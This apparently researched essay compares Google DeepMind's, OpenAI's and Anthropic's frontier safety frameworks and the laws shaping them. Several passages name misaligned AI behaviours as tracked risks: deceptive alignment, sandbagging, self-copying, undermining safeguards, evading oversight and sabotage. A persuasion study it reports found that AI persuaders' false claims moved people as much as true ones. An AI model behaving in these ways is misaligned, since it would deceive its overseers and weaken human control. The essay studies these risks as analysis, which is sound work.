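| AI will not stop improving when it reaches human level | Amplified oversight, and the use of AI for most safety research | People could check AI's work for longer than the authors expect |
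| Nobody knows when powerful AI will arrive, but 2030 is plausible | Methods that a developer could apply at short notice | If it takes decades, the plan neglects slower research that might give stronger guarantees |
| AI research may accelerate once AI does much of it | Faster safety research with AI's help | People would have more time to find and fix problems |
| Capabilities will not jump suddenly without a similar jump in computing power or research effort | Testing the plan step by step, and postponing work on dangers from much more capable systems | A danger could arrive before anyone had prepared for it |

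The evidence for some of these assumptions is stronger than for others. The computing power used to train leading models had grown about fourfold each year for 14 years, and Google DeepMind found no good argument that AI would stop improving at human level. The best chess program had an Elo rating of 3643, compared with 2882 for the highest-rated human in history, which implies that the program would score about 99% against that player.

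The case for acceleration is less certain. Shah and colleagues use an economic growth model in which A is the efficiency of AI software and I is the research effort that goes into improving it:

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × I^λ / A^β

The left side is the rate at which efficiency grows. On the right, θ is a constant, λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how much harder improvements become to find. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, c, then the research effort is c × A, because more efficient software gets more work out of the same chips. Substituting this into the equation gives:

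dA/dt = θ × c^λ × A^(λ − β + 1)

If λ is greater than β, each improvement makes the next one come faster, and growth runs away. Shah and colleagues cite estimates of λ/β by Erdil and others. For computer chess, where the data are best, the ratio was 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, a little below the critical value of 1. The median estimates in several other fields were above 1, but the difference was not statistically significant. The model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which would slow growth, and the purchase of new chips, which would speed it up. Shah and colleagues conclude only that runaway growth is plausible.

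The assumption of gradual progress matters most for the plan's scope, because it lets the authors postpone addressing some dangers, including superintelligence and goal drift, in which a system's goals change as it learns during use. They thought goal drift was some way off, partly because AI was much worse than people at learning new skills, as measured by a test called ARC-AGI. AI systems have since come close to full marks on the version the authors cited. This does not prove that goal drift is near, but the authors said that developers should watch for progress in this ability.

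The assumption also covers only what a model can do. In the interview, Shah said that a model's tendency to behave badly could change sharply between versions, because small changes late in training can have large effects. Google DeepMind therefore tests for some bad tendencies before every launch, mostly present-day harms such as inciting violence. For dangerous capabilities, it may rely on recent tests of an earlier model, with a safety margin. Gradual progress supports that practice, but it gives little reason to assume that a new model is aligned because the last one was.

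### Earlier DeepMind schemes and rival plans

In 2018 DeepMind's safety researchers divided their field into three kinds of technical problem: specification (defining what a system should do), robustness (keeping it safe in unexpected conditions) and assurance (monitoring and controlling it in use). The 2025 paper instead sorts dangers by who or what causes them, and has an obvious place for deliberate harm by users and for harm that no one intends.

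The alignment team's 2022 work on threat models (accounts of how AI could lead to catastrophe) is closer to the 2025 paper. The team already traced misalignment to specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation, the same two sources given in the later paper. ChatGPT started a commercial race in the years between, so the company's incentives changed much more than the team's explanation did. This consistency is some evidence that the researchers believe the explanation.

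Shah and colleagues compare their plan with competitors' plans and call it "most similar to Anthropic's prior discussion", meaning the 2023 essay, but with "significantly more emphasis on robust training, monitoring and security". Like Anthropic, they do not know how hard alignment will be.

Google DeepMind's 2025 paper describes OpenAI as focused on automating alignment research. DeepMind supports automation too, but sees it as "a way to accelerate alignment research, rather than as the primary aim". The paper's source for OpenAI's position is a 2022 publication by Leike and colleagues. By April 2025, when DeepMind's paper came out, Leike had left OpenAI and the Superalignment team no longer existed, so DeepMind was comparing its plan with one that OpenAI had largely stopped pursuing.

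Shah gave another reason in the interview for not preparing much for automation. He expected alignment research to look very similar to the research that makes AI more capable, so an AI system that speeds up one should also speed up the other. He was less hopeful about governance, which requires different skills and which governments may be unwilling to hand to AI.

### Why the plan leaves out mistakes and structural risks

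*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* leaves out mistakes because ordinary safety engineering is expected to handle them. The paper argues that testing and similar precautions have already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, and that the same methods should work for AI. Defences against deliberate attacks should also stop many accidents, since accidents are easier to stop than someone trying to cause damage. The paper still suggests four precautions: making AI more capable, keeping it out of situations with extreme stakes, checking its actions before it carries them out, and deploying it in stages.

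Google DeepMind names two exceptions. An AI scientist might invent a dangerous technology without realising what it could do, and in military use, competition could push people to deploy AI despite the risk of a disastrous mistake.

If safety engineering is not enough in these cases, the rest of the plan offers only limited help. Amplified oversight is meant to reveal the information a system has, so it cannot reveal a danger missing from that information. Making AI more capable would reduce mistakes, but it could also make misuse and misalignment more dangerous. Google also wants to do this for commercial reasons, so recommending it requires no sacrifice from the company.

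The military exception concerns Google's own business. Fortune's *How stalled models missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind was trying to contain an employee revolt over its defence work. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a former employee describes a campaign to stop Google from signing a military AI deal that set no limits on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. A developer can reduce this danger without new research by refusing a contract. The argument that engineers already know how to prevent mistakes is therefore weakest where Google must decide whether to accept a contract.

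Google DeepMind gives different reasons for leaving out structural risks: they are varied, each may need its own solution, and many require new institutions or political decisions that a developer cannot make alone. Its examples include people losing a sense of achievement as AI takes over their work, dictatorships that become impossible to remove, and a gradual loss of human control over politics and the economy. The company expects better alignment methods to help a little, because governments could then require AI systems to follow rules that are hard to state precisely.

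These are good reasons for technical researchers not to promise a solution, but they do not show that a developer has no influence over structural risks. A company can contribute to a harm it could not have prevented alone. Suppose three companies each want six months to test a new model, but each fears losing customers if it takes more than two. If one company takes the full six months, the other two will still release early. The danger remains, so it counts as structural, but one fewer poorly tested model is in use.

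Shah and colleagues write that restraint by some developers may achieve little if a careless one races ahead, and they hope the paper will help the industry agree on standards. Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025) contrasted their call for planning with the determination of the Trump administration and many industry leaders to beat China to AGI.

Google is in the race too. Shah said in the interview that launch schedules are very important and that companies keep them as short as possible, which pressures safety staff to finish their tests quickly. That pressure has probably grown, since Fortune reported that by August 2026 Google had fallen behind OpenAI and Anthropic and had missed three release deadlines for Gemini 3.5 Pro.

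Racing also weakens the parts of the plan that deal with misuse and misalignment, because both rely on careful testing. And if only one company blocks dangerous requests, an attacker can use another company's model. So a developer that followed the plan but ignored the race could still fail to prevent severe harm.

### A technical limit or a convenient one

The simplest explanation for the paper's scope is that technical researchers kept to problems they could work on. They say that technical work is only half of what is needed and that governance is "equally if not more important". They postpone dangers that have little to do with Google's conduct, such as goal drift, and they include misalignment, an awkward subject for a company that sells AI because it means the product itself might become an adversary.

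Shah's later comments support this explanation. He said that if he had to change careers, his top two choices would be speeding up AI governance and producing scorecards of companies' safety practices. He also said governments should watch AI companies and hold them accountable. If the team had left governance out to protect Google, its leader would be unlikely to call for more outside scrutiny of the company.

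A more critical explanation is that the scope suits Google. Racing, military sales and the effects of AI companions all raise questions about what the company chooses to build and sell. A paper that leaves these questions out can describe Google DeepMind as responsible without asking it to give up any business. The authors may not have intended this, but their employer would have had less reason to object to a paper with this scope.

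Google's caution about public statements makes it harder to choose between the explanations. Shah said the company is "very paranoid about commitments" and about anything else it says it is doing. He noted that the first version of its safety framework never used the word "commit", and said this was why he trusted Google's words more than Anthropic's or OpenAI's. If he is right, a promise from Google is stronger evidence of what it believes than the same promise from a less careful company. The lack of a promise about racing is weaker evidence, because Google would probably avoid making one even if its researchers were very worried.

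The technical explanation better accounts for the choice of what to study. The critical explanation may help explain why Google published the plan without any promises about its own conduct, although the company's general caution would also explain this.

### Whether leaders will pay for the plan

When the authors posted a summary of the paper online, one reader was pleased with it but thought safety at Google DeepMind depended more on whether its leaders would accept moderately costly measures than on whether the safety team had good plans. The reader thought the same was true of Anthropic. Asked what they would do differently if they ran Google DeepMind's safety team, the reader answered "maybe nothing".

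Another reader asked whether the safety team could veto a release, and whether the company would stop developing its most advanced AI if it could not show that a potentially dangerous system was safe. Someone replied that good plans would be useful even without such powers, and that it was encouraging that the authors could publish the paper at all.

Asked about a veto in the interview, which took place in December 2025 and came out the following June, Shah said his team's role is advisory. If he thinks a model is unsafe, he tells Anca Dragan, who has since become a co-leader of the later stages of Gemini's training. If she agrees, she can recommend against the launch, but Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can overrule her. Shah objected to the idea that a safety team needs a veto, because he sees his job as giving decision-makers the right information.

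Shah was less definite about whether the company would stop. In a passage quoted in *Rohin Shah on AGI safety*, an online discussion of the interview, he says that his team usually looks between three months and five years ahead. If it finds that the company is not prepared for a coming problem, the company might slow down, pause development or talk to governments, but he does not promise any of these.

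Shah partly agreed that planning is not the main problem. According to a summary by Wiblin, who interviewed him, Shah's team mostly knows what to do but struggles to get it done inside a complicated organisation. A single Gemini model has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements, such as speed and support for many languages, and a change that improves safety may damage one of the others. Shah advised outsiders to think of AI companies as apathetic rather than hostile. He said the companies do care about safety but can make only a few changes at a time.

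The reader blamed a lack of support from leaders, whereas Shah blamed the difficulty of changing the model. As evidence, he said that filters outside the model are much easier to update. But leaders who were reluctant to pay for safety might also approve filters first, because filters disrupt the product less. A better test of the two explanations would be whether the company adopts an expensive measure that is technically simple, such as giving outside auditors broad access. Shah favoured such access but was unsure whether it was politically feasible.

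He also said that his team used to ask Google DeepMind's researchers what had changed their minds about AI safety. With perhaps one exception, they cited advances in AI's capabilities, such as the release of GPT-4. This suggests that the researchers changed their beliefs in response to evidence about the technology, but it does not show whether the executives who approve launches shared their concerns.

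### The five questions for each area

| | Misuse | Misalignment | Mistakes | Structural risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Named?** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Ranked?** | More likely than mistakes to cause severe harm | More likely than mistakes to cause severe harm, with deceptive alignment the greatest concern | Less likely than misuse or misalignment | No |
| **Capability threshold?** | Yes, through the Frontier Safety Framework | A separate section of the framework | None in the paper | None in the paper |
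| **Resources?** | Testing, monitoring and security, with no amounts given | A dedicated safety team, with no amounts given | Left to ordinary engineering | Indirect help from alignment research |
| **Sacrifice?** | None in the paper | None in the paper | None in the paper | None in the paper |

The ranking of deceptive alignment is fairly good evidence of what the authors believe, because they also say how uncertain they are about it. But many of them work on alignment and would benefit if the company took alignment more seriously. Their low ranking of mistakes is less informative, since it supports the company's view that more capable AI will be safer in this respect.

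The evidence on **resources** is limited. Shah pointed out that DeepMind had a team working on AGI safety well before he joined, although the company did not have to pay for one. That suggests a long-standing concern, but he did not say how large the team was or how much computing power it had. According to Wiblin, Google DeepMind was hiring fewer people than Anthropic or OpenAI. Unlike OpenAI, the company never promised a particular amount of computing power, so outsiders cannot check whether its safety work received what the plan requires.

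On **sacrifice**, Shah said that Google DeepMind would not launch a model that did badly enough on its tests for present-day harms, but he gave no example of a cancelled launch. Gemini 3.5 Pro was repeatedly delayed, but three of the company's engineers told Fortune that this was because Google had not given enough priority to AI coding, so the delays are not evidence that the company gave up sales for safety.

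## Persuasion: dropped by OpenAI and added by Google DeepMind in the same year

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers that its Preparedness Framework tracks. That September, Google DeepMind added a very similar danger, "harmful manipulation", to its Frontier Safety Framework. Both companies could read the same research on AI persuasion, so the evidence alone does not explain why they made opposite choices. Between the two decisions, the European Union published a code of practice asking developers to assess manipulation. That request may explain Google DeepMind's choice better than any difference in belief.

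### How a danger enters a safety framework

A danger has to qualify before a company sets capability thresholds for it. Under the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI makes a danger a "Tracked Category" if it meets five criteria:

1. **Plausible.** OpenAI can identify a route from the AI capability to severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
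2. **Measurable.** Tests can track the capability closely.
3. **Severe.** At least one plausible scenario reaches that level of harm.
4. **Net new.** Nobody could cause the harm on the same scale, or as cheaply, with the tools available in 2021.
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to prevent it once it is under way.

OpenAI then describes how the harm could happen, sets the High and Critical thresholds, and decides in advance which test scores would suggest that a model has reached them. For biological weapons, a model reaches High if it meaningfully helps a novice trying to make a known biological threat. Staff test each new frontier model before release and report to the Safety Advisory Group, which can ask for deeper tests.

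Dangers that don't meet the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm can become "Research Categories". OpenAI promises to study these categories and develop ways to measure them, but sets no High or Critical thresholds for them.

Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff identify the main ways a model could cause severe harm and then work out the minimum abilities it would need to do so. This minimum is called a "critical capability level". Staff use an alert threshold just below it to tell when a model is getting close. If a model reaches the critical level, the company must write a safety case, an argument that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. An internal body has to accept the safety case before a general release.

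Unlike a rule about how customers may use the product, tracking a danger creates work on every major model at both companies and can delay a launch.

### The categories in each version

OpenAI began in December 2023 with four risk categories, including persuasion, and graded each from low to critical. Google DeepMind (2024) also began with four, but did not include persuasion.

| Version | Categories with thresholds | Misalignment or loss of control |
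|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; persuasion; model autonomy | Partly covered by model autonomy |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | No threshold of its own, but several related research categories |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Autonomy; biosecurity; cybersecurity; AI research and development | Partly covered by autonomy |
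| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | CBRN; cybersecurity; AI research and development | Exploratory thresholds for deceptive alignment |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | CBRN; cybersecurity; **harmful manipulation**; AI research and development | Exploratory thresholds, with further safeguards under AI research and development |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | CBRN; cybersecurity; **harmful manipulation**; AI research and development | A threshold for stealth and situational awareness |

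In 2025, OpenAI split up its model autonomy category. It kept thresholds for self-improvement but created research categories for a model's ability to act alone for long periods, copy itself, undermine safeguards, and "sandbag", which means behaving differently under test than in real use. It also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to the research categories, partly because nobody can fully study them without classified information.

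OpenAI's 2025 version still covers misalignment, but mainly as one way a tracked danger could cause harm. If a model reaches High in cybersecurity, for instance, OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment before using it widely inside the company. The online commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed this attention to internal use but found the proposed safeguards inadequate.

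Google DeepMind has moved towards a firmer threshold. In February 2025, it introduced warning levels for deceptive alignment (Google DeepMind, 2025). In September, it extended its safety cases to large internal deployments of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. The April 2026 version added a threshold for models with enough situational awareness and ability to evade basic oversight that Google cannot rule out their "significantly undermining human control". Google then has to assess the danger periodically, including from models that only its own staff use.

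According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the April 2026 version was the only one that Google DeepMind issued without a press release. Instead, the company added a short note to its September 2025 announcement. If it had wanted publicity for its concern about losing control of AI, it would probably have promoted the change more.

### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

OpenAI's 2023 *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* defined risk levels by how persuasive a model was. A "medium" model was about as persuasive as typical human writing. A "high" model could be as persuasive as someone who changes opinion across a whole country, and a "critical" one could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or below once safeguards were in place.

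OpenAI explained the removal briefly in the 2025 version. It said it already prohibits using its products to manipulate political views and investigates covert influence campaigns. It argued that many of the problems need solutions across society, and mentioned its support for technical standards and state laws that would help people trace where content came from. It also said that the risks of persuasion "do not fit the criteria for inclusion".

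OpenAI did not say which criteria persuasion fails. The most likely ones are severity and speed. A manipulated election could do enormous damage without killing anyone or causing a loss that economists could easily price, and propaganda usually works slowly enough for opponents to respond. Measurability is very unlikely to be the reason, since OpenAI had been scoring its models on persuasion for more than a year.

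These criteria appeared in the same version that removed persuasion, and OpenAI wrote them partly with Meta's framework in mind. The text doesn't show whether OpenAI chose sound criteria and then found that persuasion failed them, or chose criteria that let it drop a category it no longer wanted.

The explanation also does not show why OpenAI left persuasion out of its research categories, since it created those categories for dangers that fail the criteria. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi objected to the removal of persuasion more than to any other change. He had considered its inclusion one of the best features of the first version, because other companies' frameworks did not cover persuasion.

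OpenAI had a commercial reason to remove the category too. Its recent models had already risen to "medium" on persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). If a model had risen one more level, OpenAI could not have released it without lowering the score, which could be difficult to do without making the model less useful. OpenAI's main competitors faced no such restriction. No public evidence shows that this was the deciding factor.

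Shyam Krishna, who leads AI policy research at RAND Europe, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a problem for society and regulators, or deal with it through its other rules. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", but he was objecting to a different change, about testing models after further training. OpenAI may have been wrong to drop persuasion, but it listed the removal in its change log.

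### Why Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation

Flynn, King and Dragan announced Google DeepMind's new threshold in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (22 September 2025). A model reaches it if someone could misuse the model to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations, and severe harm could reasonably result. They said the threshold put into practice the company's earlier research on how AI manipulates people.

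The wording excludes most ordinary persuasion. An AI system that writes effective advertisements would not reach the threshold, so Google could name this danger without questioning the advertising that funds much of its business.

Google DeepMind also calls the threshold exploratory and warns that it may change substantially. The April 2026 version recommends extra protection for the weights of a model that reaches it, but not the most expensive kinds. The company cites the "lower velocity" of the harm and society's ability to defend itself against large-scale manipulation.

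OpenAI's fifth criterion excludes harms that develop slowly and can be remedied. Google DeepMind also considers harm from manipulation fairly slow and partly remediable, but it uses that judgment to decide how much security a model needs, not whether to track the danger. Although one company dropped persuasion and the other added it, they may have similar views on how dangerous persuasive AI is and disagree mainly about what a safety framework should cover.

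### How well the law explains the difference

On 10 July 2025 the European AI Office published a code of practice to help companies show that they meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, which are stricter for the most advanced ones. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) explains that independent experts prepared the code and that signing it is voluntary. Signing does not prove compliance, and a company that refuses must still meet the law in some other way.

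According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies that follow the code's safety chapter must always assess four risks: CBRN threats, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The chapter describes manipulation as strategically distorting people's beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions.

The dates fit a legal explanation of Google's decision. The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and Google DeepMind added its threshold seven weeks later. Google had also signed the EU's code of practice. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model developers see EU launch task force for code of practice* that Google, OpenAI and Microsoft joined a group of signatories that first met in January 2026. At a later meeting, the group discussed how to identify scenarios of harmful manipulation, according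 to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*.

The wording fits even better. Google DeepMind used the code's term, "harmful manipulation", where OpenAI had written "persuasion". The code's steps for companies are to identify risks, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable, and Flynn and colleagues described the same three steps in the September announcement. In the April 2026 version, Google promises a review whenever it has reason to think that the framework's adequacy, or Google's adherence to it, "has been materially undermined". The code's condition for a review is nearly identical in meaning and wording.

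OpenAI's conduct is harder to explain this way. Drafts of the code had included manipulation since November 2024, and the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) came out in March, a month before OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI did so despite the prospect of a European duty, and it did not restore the category in the months after it signed the code.

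Instead, OpenAI covered all four of the code's risks in its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026. It included manipulation in this document, which it wrote for regulators, but left it out of the one that describes its own approach. OpenAI probably made this distinction because of the law, which suggests that its leaders had not changed their minds about persuasion since April 2025.

The law also cannot explain why OpenAI tracked persuasion in 2023, because no law then required companies to publish a framework. That choice is better evidence of concern than either company's later inclusion of manipulation, although it would have required little of OpenAI until a model approached the "high" level. The law does not explain why Google DeepMind put manipulation in its main framework either, since a separate document would have been enough. The company may have cared more about the danger,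 or found one document easier to maintain than two.

### What the laws require companies to publish

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) became law a week after Google DeepMind's September update. It defines the dangers more narrowly than the EU does. New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

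| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers to cover | CBRN threats, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and any other systemic risk the company identifies | Help with CBRN weapons; cyberattacks or serious crimes by a model without meaningful human oversight; a model evading control | Nearly the same as California |
| How large the harm must be | Large-scale effects on health, safety, rights or society, with no fixed number | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident | The same as California |
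| Who sees the framework | The AI Office, with a public summary where the risks call for one | The public, with some redactions | The public, with some redactions |
| Penalty for a false statement | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for giving the European Commission misleading information | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |

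Neither state law requires companies to address the risk that a political campaign or foreign government will use AI to manipulate voters. California's act includes theft by false pretences, so it could apply to a model that defrauds people on its own, but only if a single incident caused enough damage. Of the three, only the European code requires every signatory to assess the risk of manipulation.

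The state laws also set a much lower threshold for harm than OpenAI does. A disaster that killed 100 people could count as catastrophic in California, while OpenAI's Preparedness Framework reserves "severe harm" for thousands of deaths or grave injuries. A company can therefore leave a danger out of its own framework because the harm would be too small, and still have to report on it to a regulator.

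Every signatory has to assess manipulation, so its inclusion in a framework is now weak evidence of what a company believes about the risk. The threshold the company sets and the amount it spends on tests are better evidence.

But a required category is easier to enforce. OpenAI removed persuasion in 2025 by publishing a new version of its framework with a paragraph of explanation, and nobody outside the company could stop it. If a signatory dropped manipulation from its assessments today, the AI Office could demand documents and ask for reasons, and the Commission could fine the company for breaching the AI Act. People who mainly want protection from a danger may reasonably prefer a legal duty, even if the company doesn't believe in it, to a sincere commitment that the company can drop.

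Legal duties can also make voluntary statements shorter. In California, each promise a company adds to its framework is now another one the state could investigate it for breaking. A company that worries about persuasion might leave the subject out of its framework and work on it privately. Since 2026, a danger's omission from a framework has therefore been weaker evidence that the company doesn't care about it than it was in 2023.

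### Whether the danger had faded

OpenAI would have had a good reason to drop persuasion if AI had turned out to be poor at it. The best evidence on how well AI persuades comes from *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint first released in June 2026. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, funded the research and employed several of the researchers. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, too late to influence either company's decision. The experiments included 18,978 conversations aimed at persuading 6,923 people.

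In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a human or an AI persuader, and then rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a human or an AI. A control group talked to a chatbot about a nonpolitical topic. The AI systems, which included models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, had instructions to rely on information.

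The human persuaders ranged from members of the public to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most later returned for eight hours of coaching, when they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

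| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's own effect varied slightly between experiments, so the two columns do not add up to a single figure. No individual human persuader did reliably better than the AI.

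The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and message length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made fewer checkable claims per conversation, about 12 instead of 37. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people could barely tell when a persuader was making things up.

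The fourth experiment measured behaviour. People received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to fundraisers from a company that had once raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and the fundraisers by about 7 pence.

Most of the effect had worn off when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. They also found no lasting effect on donations. The participants were paid volunteers who talked to strangers by text for a median of 14 minutes, and a campaign would struggle to get that much attention from most voters.

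These results are strong evidence that AI's persuasive ability had not faded. The models would probably rank above "medium" on OpenAI's 2023 scale, since they outdid expert persuaders and not just typical human writing. They do not clearly reach "high", because a 13-point shift that shrinks to 2 points within months is far from changing a country's opinion.

But OpenAI said that persuasion was the wrong kind of danger for its framework, not that its models were unpersuasive. The results partly support that position, because an effect that fades gives society time to respond. They count more heavily against its decision not to make persuasion a research category, because nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations have a lasting effect. AI companies are well placed to find out, since their customers may talk to the same chatbot every day.

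### The five questions for persuasion

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| **Named?** | Yes in 2023, and again in the 2026 document for regulators | Yes, since September 2025 |
| **Ranked?** | Below both the tracked and the research categories since April 2025 | Not ranked, but marked as exploratory |
| **Capability threshold?** | Until April 2025, and none in the 2025 Preparedness Framework | Yes, though it may change |
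| **Resources?** | Studies of emotional effects and investigations of influence campaigns, with no amounts given | New tests and a study with human participants, with no amounts given |
| **Sacrifice?** | A ban on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying | No cancelled or delayed release |

OpenAI's ban on political campaigning is easy to overlook because it is not part of the Preparedness Framework. Campaigns and lobbyists would presumably pay for a system that out-argues champion debaters, so the ban turns away some customers. It also protects the company from scandal, and the lost income is probably small compared with its other revenue. Still, the ban is a better sign of concern than a risk category that a regulator requires.

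The evidence of resources spent on persuasion risk is stronger for Google DeepMind than for OpenAI. When Axios asked what it was doing about manipulation, Google DeepMind pointed to its new tests, some with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). In March 2026 it described a study that randomly assigned people to no AI, an AI with explicit steering or an AI without it, then measured changes in attitude and behaviour (Google DeepMind, 2026). Google needs such tests to meet its European duties, so the spending is weaker evidence of its beliefs than it would have been in 2023.

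The threshold has not yet constrained Google. If a Gemini model reached it, Google DeepMind could still release the model after reducing the risk to a level it considered acceptable. In judging the risk, it may consider whether other companies already offer equally capable models with weaker safeguards. Models from several companies already out-argue experts, so Google could argue that one more would add little risk.

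## Anthropic's promise to pause and its removal in 2026

OpenAI removed a danger from its framework in 2025. Anthropic kept the main dangers in its own framework, but in February 2026 it withdrew its most demanding promise about them. Since September 2023, it had promised to stop training more capable models whenever its safeguards fell behind the models' abilities. It now promises to delay only in certain situations, which depend on what its competitors are doing.

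### How the original promise worked

Anthropic (2023) wrote the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy to prevent catastrophes that an AI model causes directly, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It thought such a catastrophe could come from people misusing a model, for example to make biological weapons, or from a model copying itself and acting against its developers' wishes.

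Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which it based loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous pathogens:

| Level | What the model can do | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Nothing that could cause a catastrophe, like a chess program | None |
| ASL-2 | Shows early signs of dangerous abilities, such as giving unreliable information about biological weapons | Security against opportunistic attackers, training to refuse harmful requests, and tests for signs of ASL-3 |
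| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows early signs of being able to copy itself | Security that most criminals could not beat and states could beat only at significant expense, plus testing in which experts fail to get dangerous help |
| ASL-4 | Left undefined until Anthropic was about to train an ASL-3 model | Left undefined |

Anthropic promised to test a model every three months and each time its "effective compute" grew fourfold. Effective compute is roughly the computing power that would have produced the same model without improvements in training methods. The tests were supposed to give a warning while the model would still need six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. A model that narrowly avoided a warning should therefore have been tested again, after a fourfold increase at most, before it became dangerous.

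If a test gave a warning and the next level's safeguards were ready, Anthropic would switch them on and continue training. If they were not ready, it would pause training and check whether the warning was a false alarm. If the danger was real, training could not resume until Anthropic had defined the next level and put its security measures in place. If a model had already reached the next level, Anthropic would lock down the weights and consider deleting them.

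Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause. It wrote that dangerous models from other companies would not make the same danger acceptable in its own. It allowed an exception in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The board could also change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

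In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its response to the British government's interest in such policies, Anthropic called the pause commitment perhaps the most notable part of its policy and said it was adopting the policy unilaterally. Anthropic would have been embarrassed to break such a specific commitment, but it had to do little to keep it until a model approached the next level.

### Smaller changes in 2024 and 2025

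Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) kept the promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, but changed which abilities would require stronger ones. A model's ability to copy itself now prompted more tests instead of automatically requiring stronger safeguards. Anthropic added a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI development. It also extended the testing interval to six months and dropped the sixfold buffer, because nobody could yet measure it reliably. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) admits that one set of tests under the first version was three days late and that the tests in one area were not designed to establish the buffer.

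In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each level before building models that needed the level below. Within two months it activated its ASL-3 safeguards, and the old promise would have required it to define ASL-4 by then. In May it also narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that the standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal the weights. Anthropic argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people getting past a model's safeguards, not from theft.

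Anthropic therefore relaxed some requirements just as they were about to apply. But it put the main ASL-3 safeguards in place. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) also still opened with the promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate protection. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, treats the pause commitment as part of every version before the 2026 rewrite.

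### What version 3.0 requires

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. It distinguishes between what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors and what it thinks every leading developer should do. Anthropic writes of its recommendations for all leading developers that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| Danger | What Anthropic plans to do alone | What it recommends for the whole industry |
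|---|---|---|
| AI helps people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons | Keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that neither users nor thieves become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| AI helps experts to make new weapons far deadlier than COVID-19 | Extend those safeguards to more uses, and warn policymakers about the worst threats | The same argument, but strong enough to cover well-funded teams |
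| An AI system with access to sensitive assets commits sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely | Report on models' abilities, their tendencies and how Anthropic monitors them | A strong argument that AI systems will not do this |
| AI doubles the pace of AI progress | Research better security, keep records of all critical development work, test alignment and seek outside review | A strong argument that no state, no insider (including the chief executive) and no AI system will cause a catastrophe |

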